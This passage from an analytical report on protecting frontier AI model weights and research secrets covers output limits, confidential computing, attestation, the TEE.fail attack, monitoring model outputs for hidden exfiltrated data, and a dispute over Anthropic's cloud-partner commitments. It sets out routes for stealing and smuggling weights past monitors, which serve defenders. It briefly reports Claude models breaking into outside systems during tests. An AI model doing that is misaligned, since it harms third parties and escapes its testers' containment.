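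RAND also suggests putting a fake weights file on a poorly protected server that no employee should be using, with an alarm that goes off if someone opens the file. Many of the experts thought such traps were ineffective, although the idea sounds cheap and sensible.

A hidden mark could help the laboratory match a stolen copy to the right entry in its register. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a mark that encodes the time and place of a copy in the weights. They could still read it after ordinary fine-tuning of a small model, and adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

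### Three ways to use weights without taking them

SL3 forbids even authorised users to read the weights directly in normal work. Instead, they use one of three arrangements.

The security team approves a short list of operations. For the public service, the only operation accepts text and returns the model's answer. Researchers who fine-tune the model need two more. One accepts numbers that represent the input and returns the last layer's results. The other accepts gradients, which show how those results should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the input.

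An operation that looks harmless can still leak the weights. For example, an engineer might want a function that returns one weight at a time for debugging. A 1-terabyte model with two bytes per weight has 500 billion weights. A program that called the function a thousand times a second would take about 16 years to copy them all, but at a million times a second it would take less than six days. RAND gives a less obvious example, a function that lets engineers supply their own formula for measuring the model's errors and returns the result. An engineer could write a formula that returns the weights instead.

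Even a well-designed public service may reveal some of a model's weights. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries. Experts' opinions on whether anyone could recover a complete model this way ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

A laboratory can let researchers run any program they like on a machine that holds the weights, but limit how much data can leave it. In RAND's example, one connection only accepts code and data, and the other returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. This suits researchers whose experiments change from day to day, because the security team doesn't have to approve each new function.

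**An isolated room.** Engineers who need to see the weights can work in a room where the computer or network has no outside connections. They can run any code there and read as much as they like. Security staff make sure that no storage devices or other electronics enter or leave.

The room's protection relies on how slowly people can carry data out in their heads or on paper. An engineer who copied two hexadecimal digits a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 14,000 years to write out 100 gigabytes. A memory card could hold all of it, so the protection depends on the search at the door. RAND expects digital devices to become harder to keep out.

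Isolation can also fail by accident. Many classified networks run programs that keep trying to reach the internet, to test whether the network is cut off. One expert said that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

Neither the isolated room nor the output limit protects a key. The same engineer could write down a 256-bit key in 32 seconds, and 400 kilobytes is enough for 12,500 such keys. If the laboratory also has an encrypted copy of the weights somewhere less secure, anyone who gets the key can decrypt that copy instead. The keys therefore have to stay in hardware that doesn't release them, even to people who are allowed to read the weights.

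Some researchers will dislike these arrangements because many common tools for debugging a model, or for studying what happens inside it, require full access to the weights. A laboratory at SL3 would have to rewrite the tools, run them behind an output limit or move the work into the isolated room.

### How many people should have access

RAND would allow at most 100 people to have output-limited access, 50 to access the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights. The same person may count towards more than one total. All permissions would expire unless renewed.

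The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND reports little of the argument behind either position.

Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights lowers the risk of a leak. If each person has the 0.1% yearly chance of leaking them assumed earlier, the risk is 39% a year with 500 people and 2% with 20. Each authorised person also has a laptop and login details that an outsider might steal, and 20 people are easier to monitor properly than 500.

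However, a laboratory may have hundreds of people whose work involves the model. If only a few can access it, they delay everyone else, including researchers who want to find out whether the model is dangerous. Reducing the number of staff with access also does little against an intruder who breaks into the server directly, and a recruiter who learns the names of those with access knows whom to approach.

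Someone who can only send questions to a model is a much smaller risk than someone who can copy the weights to a drive, so RAND sets different ceilings for different kinds of access. It would let up to 20 people copy the weights, which is about as few as the stricter experts wanted, and up to 100 run their own code, which is well above that number. The compromise seems reasonable to the extent that the output limit stops those 100 people from getting the weights out.

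### How much data can leave

At 400 kilobytes an hour, a server can release

400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB

in a year, or 0.35% of a 1-terabyte model. (RAND also gives this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is nearly 900.) Taking the whole file would require 285 years.

A thief probably doesn't need the whole file. Models often store each weight in 16 bits but still work fairly well with four, which reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given word, and perhaps a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. That would reduce the amount to copy to about 63 gigabytes.

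RAND therefore advises laboratories to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size, and preferably even less. For a 1-terabyte model, a laboratory should treat a leak of 100 gigabytes as a leak of the whole model.

As another option, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte. The table compares this with the other limits.

| Limit | Maximum output in a year | Time to take 100 GB |
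|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 29 years |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 100 months |
| Fifty accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 2 months |
| All accounts together, at 1% of the model a year | 10 GB | 10 years |

One account would need a hundred months, or more than eight years, and by then the model would probably be of little interest. Fifty accounts, which RAND mentions as a possible maximum, could together take the same amount in two months. If all 100 people allowed output-limited access had such a quota, one month would be enough. An intruder who controlled the login system could use all the accounts without their holders' help.

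The laboratory therefore has to cap the total as well as each person's share. RAND recommends a total limit, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, 1% is 10 gigabytes, one-sixtieth of what the fifty quotas allow. Divided equally, that would give each account about 17 megabytes a month, which is plenty for test scores and graphs but very little for someone who wants to study large amounts of data from inside the model.

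A low limit also gives the laboratory more time to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for this. If the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, the chance that he remains undetected for *T* days is

(1 − p)ᵀ

If *p*, the daily chance of detection, is the assumed 0.1%, a thief who needs two months has a 94% chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs ten years has about a 3% chance. The 0.1% is a guess, and the chance of detection would probably rise if the thief moved data faster, but the calculation shows how a limit can be useful without making theft impossible.

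At SL4, hardware limits the total output through every network connection, for example to 5% of the model a year. A thief who used the whole allowance would get 100 gigabytes of a 1-terabyte model in two years. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means. A thief could take the same 100 gigabytes in two months under this limit, so it offers little protection by itself unless the model is much larger. SL5 relies more on having several people review everything that leaves.

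### The dispute over output limits

RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful for preventing theft, with little effect on legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The report gives little explanation for the disagreement.

Part of the answer may be that the experts had different systems in mind. A researcher who runs an experiment overnight may need only a page of results in the morning, so a strict limit on outgoing data would hardly affect her. Brown and colleagues, however, assume a public service with about 100 million users a day. If each user receives ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes, the service sends out 3 terabytes a day and would use up a yearly allowance of 50 gigabytes in 24 minutes. Images, speech or video would need far more data.

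The laboratory could spread the service over thousands of protected machines, each with a small allowance for outgoing data. But an intruder who controlled many of them could take a different part of the weights from each. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the model, perhaps before anyone has time to react.

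This makes a fixed limit on total output a sensible control for research machines but a poor fit for a popular service. SL3 partly avoids this problem by letting the public service use vetted functions instead. It also limits how fast any one account can receive answers and has staff watch for unusual traffic. These restrictions don't help much if an intruder controls the server that produces the answers, because he could open ordinary customer accounts and hide pieces of the weights in the text the server sends them.

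### Checking the model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking those answers on a separate, isolated server. A language model writes one token at a time, using random numbers to choose among likely continuations. If the checking server has the same model, question and starting value for the random numbers, it should choose almost exactly the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and the checking server can detect those changes.

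The match isn't perfect, because different computers round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a token. An intruder could hide data in those variations. In tests on an openly available model with 30 billion weights, the researchers report that their method reduced the share of output that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, they estimate theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

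This is a large improvement, though RAND's discount makes it smaller. An intruder who takes 0.5% of a terabyte a day gets 5 gigabytes daily, so 100 gigabytes would take him 20 days. The security team may find him in that time, but the model won't be obsolete by then.

Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. In a million checks of legitimate output, the first rate would produce 10,000 false alarms and the second 100. Security staff could investigate 100 but would soon start ignoring 10,000. The checking server must also be secure, because an intruder who controls both servers can approve his own messages.

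### How much smaller a thief can make the model

The discount may be too small. Companies normally compress a model so that it still runs quickly and well straight away, but a thief can compress it further, until it works badly, and then repair it with extra training on his own computers.

Brown and colleagues compressed a small model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, making it about 14 times smaller (they report 16 times). They then trained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. The compressed model scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original.

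The results for larger models are less clear. A model with seven billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test when the researchers compressed it to about 1.5 bits per weight, although they gave it much less repair training. For a model with 70 billion weights, they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and didn't run full tests of its abilities. Larger models seemed easier to compress on that measure, which makes the claim of up to hundredfold compression worth worrying about, but the researchers haven't shown that a large model would still be useful after it.

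In another experiment, training a model to be harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%, so a laboratory can't count on it to restore its margin.

If a thief could compress a 1-terabyte model a hundredfold, he would need to take only 10 gigabytes. With total output capped at 1% of the model's size a year, that would take one year instead of ten. Assuming a 0.1% chance of detection each day, his chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 3% to 69%. Larger models would help the defender, but RAND warns that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. To make the theft take ten years again, the laboratory would have to cut its total output to 1 gigabyte a year. Split equally among fifty researchers, that is about 1.7 megabytes each per month, roughly the size of one photograph.

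## Weights on partners' machines

Output limits and isolated rooms work only where the developer controls the building and the network, but AI developers also run their models on other people's machines. They rent computers from cloud companies because large data centres take years to build. They let the same companies resell the model because many customers already keep their data with them. A bank may refuse to send its records elsewhere, and a weapons laboratory can't send classified questions to a server on the internet, so the model has to run on the customer's own machines. Each of these arrangements gives people outside the developer physical control of a machine that holds the weights.

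### Who could read each copy

In a rented cloud, the most powerful outsider is the company that owns the computers. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the parties involved when a customer queries a model on Model Vault Encrypted, a hosted service from the Canadian AI developer. One is the infrastructure provider, which supplies the machines and the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among several users. Without special protection, the provider can read anything in the computer's main memory, even if its contract forbids this. That includes the weights whenever a program loads them there in readable form.

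Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted uses confidential computing, which runs a program in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Cohere's stated goal is to hide customers' questions and the model's answers. But the weights pass through the same memory, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, so they should get the same protection. An Intel service checks that the machine is in the right state, but Intel doesn't need to hold the key to the weights, which can stay with whoever supplied them.

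Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all resell Anthropic's Claude on their clouds. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka infers that Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres because it is sold in many regions. This is reasonable, but a cloud company can also pass requests from one region to another, so there may be fewer copies than regions.

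Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied to Habryka that he didn't think "thousands of people at our partners have authorized access to model weights". This suggests that some people at the partners do, though he gave no figure. He added that someone with authorised access may still be unable to take a copy away. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, declined to discuss specific partnerships, so it is unclear who holds the keys.

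A customer who runs the model on their own premises can unplug the machine and take it apart. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design that would suit this case. The developer encrypts and signs the weights before sending them out, and they can be decrypted only on a machine that has passed a check. A customer who removes the disk gets only an encrypted file. The design depends on the developer controlling the release of the key. If the customer controls it, encryption still protects the weights from outside thieves, but the customer can decrypt them.

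### The copy at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says that the company would work with Microsoft, and that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3. A copy of o3's weights must therefore be on a government computer.

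Reports that people physically carried o3's weights to Los Alamos are plausible but unconfirmed. The model runs there on Venado, which is now on a network cut off from the internet, so nobody can simply download the weights onto it. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. But OpenAI could have delivered the weights over an ordinary connection before Venado moved to that network.

A developer can make carrying weights by hand safer by encrypting the drive and sending the key separately, so that a thief has to intercept both. Protecting the weights after delivery is harder. OpenAI's servers can't reach a machine on the classified network to send it the key, so someone inside the network has to supply the key or run the service that releases it. Unless the hardware prevents it, that person can also decrypt the weights. The scientists who put questions to o3 don't need access to the key or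 the decrypted weights.

### Unlocking an encrypted model

Suppose a developer wants to run a 1-terabyte model on a partner's computer without letting the partner read the weights. Details vary between products, but a typical delivery goes as follows.

1. The developer generates a 32-byte key in a hardware security module (HSM), encrypts the weights with it and signs the encrypted file, so that the receiving machine can detect any changes.
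2. The partner copies the encrypted file to its computer. It can make as many backups as it likes.
3. The computer starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off environment whose memory the processor encrypts. The graphics chips that will run the model switch to a protected mode of their own.
4. The processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. Inside the protected memory, that software creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
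5. The developer's key service sends the computer a random number. The processor signs a report containing the random number, the hash and the new public key.
6. The key service checks that a genuine chip signed the report, that the hash is on its list of approved software and that the random number is the one it has just sent. An old report, recorded when the computer was still in good order, would have the wrong number.
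7. If everything matches, the service encrypts the 32-byte key under the new public key and sends it. Only the software in the protected memory has the private key that can open it.
8. That software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

The signed report is called an attestation. If an administrator at the partner adds a debugging tool that can copy memory, the hash changes, so the key service finds no match and the weights stay encrypted.

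The main processor and the graphics chips both need protection. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by the Stanford University group Hazy Research, identifies Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics chip to support confidential computing. But a program on the main processor starts the H100's work and handles the weights in readable form. If that program isn't protected, an operator could read the weights before they reach the H100.

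A hash also proves only which program is running, not whether it is safe. Hazy Research points out that a cloud company may supply part of the software in the virtual machine. The developer then has to be able to inspect that code or bring its own. Otherwise, the hash correctly identifies software that the developer has never examined.

Customers may also want to check the machine. A bank that sends private records to a model, for example, needs evidence that the software won't keep them. Red Hat says attestation must be mutual when both the model and the data are secret.

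### Exchanging a terabyte for 32 bytes

With encryption, the developer has to protect a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights, but it must also trust the chip maker's signing keys. It can send the encrypted file over an ordinary network, and losing a drive means only the expense of replacing it. The developer also gets a limited way to recall its weights. If it falls out with a partner, it can stop releasing the key, and the partner can't load the model again after the next restart. This works only if nobody has already extracted the weights or the key.

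The key is short enough to get past any output limit, so it has to stay in hardware. The approved-software list needs just as much protection, because an insider who can add a hash to it can get the weights without stealing the key. He can approve a program that copies the weights to a disk and start it on the partner's machine, and the key service will release the key as usual. The list rarely changes, so a developer can require several people to approve each change.

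The chip maker's role is like that of a certificate authority such as DigiNotar. Each processor signs reports with its own attestation key, and the maker vouches for that key with a higher-level signing key. A thief who has the maker's signing key can vouch for a processor that doesn't exist. He can then send the key service a valid report from an ordinary computer, receive the 32-byte key and decrypt the weights. He also needs the encrypted file, but the developer may have guarded it less carefully because it was encrypted.

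A thief can also manage with the attestation key of a single processor if the key service accepts any genuine chip of the right type. Suppose that a million such chips are in use, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of somebody extracting its key. (The figures are invented.) The chance that at least one key gets out within a year is

1 − 0.999999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the service accepts only the 2,000 chips that the developer knows its partner has installed, the chance falls to about 0.2%, but somebody has to update the list whenever a technician replaces a broken server. Chip makers can also revoke an attestation key, but only after they learn that someone has extracted it.

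*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a thief would have to break the same protections to steal the weights as to read users' questions. Developers and customers therefore share an interest in making the protections work, but one flaw in the hardware could expose both the weights and the questions.

### An attack on the hardware

Confidential computing protects best against intruders who come in over the network or through the hypervisor, and less well against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack named after "trusted execution environment", the industry's term for such a protected environment.

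The attack needs physical access to the server, administrator rights on it and equipment that costs less than $1,000. The researchers recovered secret keys from recent Intel and AMD machines by observing the traffic between processor and memory. These included attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and the researchers could use them to forge reports that would pass as genuine. They also used the attack to undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics chips, so that work could appear to be running in protected mode when it wasn't.

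In reply, Intel and AMD repeated their position that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. That leaves a risk for an AI developer with weights in someone else's data centre, because the people who run the data centre may have the physical access that the attack requires.

A thief who never goes near the developer's servers could buy a similar machine, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to deceive a service that accepts any genuine chip. The service can block this attack by accepting only listed machines. The remaining risk is an attack by someone at the partner's site, where guards, cameras and locked cabinets have to provide the protection that the chip can't.

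### Whether a promise covers the cloud company's staff

Anthropic's public safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, led to a dispute about this risk. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, set out a security standard called ASL-3 for models that might significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under that standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against attempts to steal weights by most attackers, including corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The promise excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

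A footnote to the words "internal employees" also excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as insiders who have access to systems that process the weights or who can request that access. Anthropic (2026) describes the change that added this exclusion as a minor revision. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking the promise in its policy to protect Claude's weights from corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have such a team. If a senior executive ordered the team to steal Claude, it could walk up to a machine running the model and alter the access logs afterwards. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

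He considered the theft unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year, and about a 50% chance that at least one had a capable team. He also said that Anthropic's choice wasn't especially reckless, but he objected that Anthropic promised more in its policy than it was doing.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected on Twitter that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka answered with an example. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then

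0.3 × 0.1 = 3%

of the company's value. The theft pays on average only if getting caught would cost less than 30% of that value, since a tenth of 30% is also 3%. That isn't absurd for a company facing a fine and lost customers. But the executives who gave the order could go to prison, as Hodak also pointed out, and a higher share price would be poor compensation. Habryka cited Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what he thought was a smaller prize.

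Anthropic gave two replies. Clinton wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Karnofsky said the May revision had put the scenario outside the policy's scope. He counted people at a partner as insiders if they had the relevant access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported this view. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their customers.

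Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people. Habryka and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that most of the exempt people would be at Anthropic itself. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and after asking around, he still wasn't sure why the footnote referred to systems that process the weights.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote qualifies "internal employees", while the policy lists corporate espionage teams separately. Karnofsky's definition isn't unusual, since security specialists often count contractors and suppliers as insiders. But once he limited the exemption to people with authorised access to the weights, it no longer covered a data-centre manager who can enter the building but has no permission to read the weights. Karnofsky thought such a person would find it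 quite difficult to take them, though he wasn't personally confident of that.

It is harder to say whether such a theft would succeed. One commenter defended Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data, even for maintenance. The security company NCC Group had reviewed Nitro and found no gap that would undermine this claim. The review is good evidence that a dishonest administrator could not steal the weights through software alone. It is less reassuring about a team that can tamper with the hardware, and Habryka replied that people with such access have a long history of defeating computer security.

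TEE.fail, published the month before his post, supports that general point, but it doesn't show that the same method works on the machines that run Claude.

Habryka's evidence about Anthropic's arrangements was indirect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for protecting weights and users' data with confidential computing. Habryka took its recommendations as a sign that the data centres Anthropic uses don't yet meet them. That may be true, but a proposed design doesn't show how much of it a company has already installed. Clinton was in a position to know, but he gave no details that an outsider could check.

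Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. At that level, it recommends that developers show that theft of the weights won't make individuals or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to Karnofsky's position in the dispute, when he said his main concern was terrorists. A theft by Microsoft would badly damage Anthropic, but it wouldn't obviously give terrorists the weights.

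For models that could automate the work of whole research teams, the new policy recommends much stronger security, roughly RAND's SL4. It also recommends that developers ensure that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access wouldn't be much more able to cause a catastrophe. Companies that accept a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the large cloud companies joined such a regime, a developer could apparently stop planning for the theft that Habryka described, although their joining wouldn't make that theft physically harder.

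Under the policy, one Anthropic official reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with its rules. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports but may remove sensitive details about the organisations it works with, so outsiders may be unable to find out which partners could read the weights.

In an entry dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres. It expected this security to matter more as it built its own data centres and ran more "bare-metal" deployments, in which the tenant runs its software without the cloud company's hypervisor. This gives the cloud company one fewer way to read memory, but its technicians can still open the machine's case. In a data centre that Anthropic owns, the technicians work for Anthropic or its contractors, so they are clearly insiders.

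### Vendors, testers and reviewers

Developers also give some people logins that let them use a model without possessing its weights. A vendor may need one to build or check a product, and an outside tester may need one to try an unreleased model.

| Person | What the person can obtain | How the developer can respond to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor or tester with a login | Answers from the model | Cancel the login |
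| Reviewer of confidential reports | Facts about the model, perhaps including its architecture | Sue the reviewer, but the facts are out |
| Cloud operator without confidential computing | A readable copy of the weights | Stop sending new models; the copy still works |
| Cloud operator with confidential computing | An encrypted copy, unless the protection fails | Stop releasing the key |

Cancelling a stolen login doesn't take back the answers already obtained, which may include working attack code or instructions that the public model would refuse to give. The risk is greatest when the tester has a model with weaker safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to share such models with trusted users, but required other controls that gave equivalent assurance, such as vetting, monitoring and logging.

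Under version 3.4, outside experts who assess Anthropic's risk reports may receive nearly complete copies, and must not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture or size. A reviewer can't run the model with this information, but the details on a reviewer's laptop could save some work for a thief who already had the weights.

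## Compartments, vetting and public commitments, 2025 and 2026

A rival with enough computers may be able to use a leaked architecture to build a similar model. AI developers therefore try to keep their research methods secret as well as their weights. The methods are harder to protect because researchers have to know them to work on them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's 2024 study of weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems work better or cost less. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole that method before publication could have improved every model they trained from then on, though the theft wouldn't have given them a model to run.

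They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over a year, the saving comes to a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A developer whose methods are a year out of date therefore needs nearly three times the leader's computing power to get the same result. A thief can save that much only if he has the computers, data and engineers to use what he stole. Some methods also lose their value within weeks because others discover them.

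### Ideas that fit in a memory

A laboratory can let hundreds of people use a model while only a few can copy its weights, and RAND's ceilings on access depend on this. It usually can't protect an idea the same way, because an engineer who is improving a training method has to understand it and will then remember it.

Output limits barely help either. A page of notes takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a connection limited to 400 kilobytes an hour could carry about 130 pages in that time. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

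Some insights are much larger, such as a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A laboratory could keep the pipeline on a server and let engineers run it without downloading it. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so protecting the methods requires protecting the weights.

The researchers list 44 attack vectors, six of them new since the 2024 study. The new ones include former employees, people who coax information out of researchers in conversation, people who read a screen over a researcher's shoulder, and surveillance inside the building, which prosecutors allege happened at OpenAI. An attacker might also poison training data so that the finished model leaks secrets.

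Twenty experts assessed the list in connection with a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged that even amateurs could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore mainly shows that the experts agreed an attack was feasible, and doesn't measure how likely it was to succeed.

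### Five levels of compartments

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets so that each person can access only the part their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the main defence for ideas. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five groups of attackers as the security levels for model weights. ISL1 adds little to ordinary computer security, but the higher levels add much more.

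| Level | Rules for compartments | Rules for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with a list of members and its own secrecy agreement | Screening of new staff; software that looks for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
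| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; two people present for the most sensitive material | Limits on foreign travel; reporting of relationships; review of publications; compulsory holidays |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings; nobody belongs to two of the top compartments | Security clearance or an equivalent check; no remote work; perhaps living quarters on site |

At ISL3, a laboratory labels its documents by sensitivity, and its file system can block anyone from copying a labelled file to the wrong place. At ISL4, the operating system or hypervisor has to keep compartments apart, so that even an administrator in one can't read files in another. Compulsory holidays give a colleague time to notice anything the regular operator has been covering up.

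ISL4 also includes "canary traps", in which the laboratory plants false information. If each group gets a different false detail, the version that leaks shows which group it came from. Film studios marked scenes on discs for the same reason. Two recipients can defeat either method by comparing what they received. A false detail in a training method could also waste an honest researcher's time.

Suppose a laboratory has 600 researchers, 20 managers and twelve secret methods, and each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking everything they know. These figures are again invented. If everyone knows all twelve methods, there is a 46% chance each year that somebody leaks them all. The laboratory then splits the researchers into twelve groups of 50, each knowing one method, while the managers still know all twelve.

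| | Everyone knows everything | Twelve compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that something leaks | 46% | 46% |
| Chance that a particular method leaks | 46% | 6.8% |
| Chance that one person leaks all twelve | 46% | 2% |

The compartments don't make anyone more honest, so the chance of some leak stays the same, but most leaks now expose one method instead of twelve. Only a manager could still leak all twelve alone. That makes the ISL5 rule against belonging to two top compartments important but awkward, since somebody has to decide how the twelve methods fit together.

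An AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase complicates this arrangement, because it may answer a question from one compartment with material from another. Like one of the managers, it has access to secrets from multiple compartments, but anyone can ask it for them. ISL4 forbids coding assistants that run on outside computers. A local assistant would still need the same restrictions as the employee using it.

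### What the compartments cost

A laboratory of 600 researchers without compartments has 179,700 pairs of colleagues who can discuss a secret method. Splitting the researchers into twelve separate groups of 50 reduces that to 14,700 pairs, about 8% as many. Most of the forbidden pairs would never have talked anyway, but nobody can predict which conversations would have produced something useful.

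Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL3 to cause noticeable inconvenience, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how the whole organisation works. Their experts mostly agreed that the danger was real and that strong security would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Specialists from the intelligence world generally thought shielded, soundproofed rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it. These are informed opinions, and settling the matter would require comparing research groups with and without the restrictions.

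Compartments may hinder safety research more than most other work. Someone investigating why a model lies to its users might need its training data, the method used to reward its answers and the records of its use, which could sit in three separate compartments. She may miss the cause without access to all three, but that access would make her one of the most damaging people for an adversary to recruit.

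Anthropic's handling of its risk reports is a mild example of this trade-off. The company used to promise complete copies to all staff with ordinary clearance. In July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reduced this to at least 200 employees, while everyone else with ordinary clearance gets a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter compartments as the company grew. It also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading. Two hundred readers are probably enough for that, provided they aren't all from the teams that wrote the report.

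Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it resumed them under new rules that require testers to use hardened environments without internet access and to monitor the model continuously. The aim was to contain the models, so the pause is only indirect evidence about secrecy, but it suggests that outside testing may be one of the first things to stop when a laboratory tightens its security.

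### Vetting and nationality

The 2026 RAND experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying were a primary risk to research ideas. The older cases support this view. For example, a check of Jerry Whitworth's finances in 1980 might have revealed $100,000 from John Walker.

A company can check references and court records, but it can't see what an intelligence service knows about an applicant. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments and laboratories cooperate on vetting adapted for AI work, among other things. The paper draws on input from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Three of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that several recommendations could bring the company business. Vetting isn't among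 the services the paper names, so the conflict matters less here. The participants didn't rank vetting among their top ten priorities, though they ranked confidential computing fourth and tamper-resistant hardware for weights eighth.

Requiring US security clearances raises a fairness problem, because they normally go only to citizens and many AI researchers in the country are foreign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would accept an equivalent process at ISL5, which leaves room to judge people individually. Their rules on travel and relationships would still burden employees with families abroad the most.

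The argument for considering nationality is that some governments can threaten an employee's relatives or appeal to his loyalty. Linwei Ding's ties to Chinese start-ups show that a foreign connection can matter. Walker, Whitworth and Ronald Pelton were all Americans who betrayed American secrets, so citizenship does not guarantee loyalty. But their cases don't show that nationality is irrelevant to the risk, because the Navy and NSA hired Americans for such work and so had few foreigners who could have betrayed them.

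Suppose that 200 people know a secret. Of these, 160 each have a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking it, and 40 from a particular country each have a 0.5% chance because their government pressures them. The chance that at least one person leaks it is 30% a year. Excluding the 40 halves this to 15%, but on average 39.8 of them would have leaked nothing that year. The laboratory could also reach 15% by cutting the list to 89 people without regard to nationality, though 111 people would lose access instead of 40.

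So a rule based on nationality looks efficient if one accepts the fivefold difference, but I invented that number for the calculation, and there is no good public figure. Any such rule would certainly exclude honest people. Watching what people do with secrets is fairer, and it would have worked better in Ding's case, since Google had records of his uploads for 19 months before anyone looked at them.

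### What Anthropic promises and what it describes

Anthropic has published statements about its internal controls that go beyond a promise to resist theft. Some bind the company much more firmly than others.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
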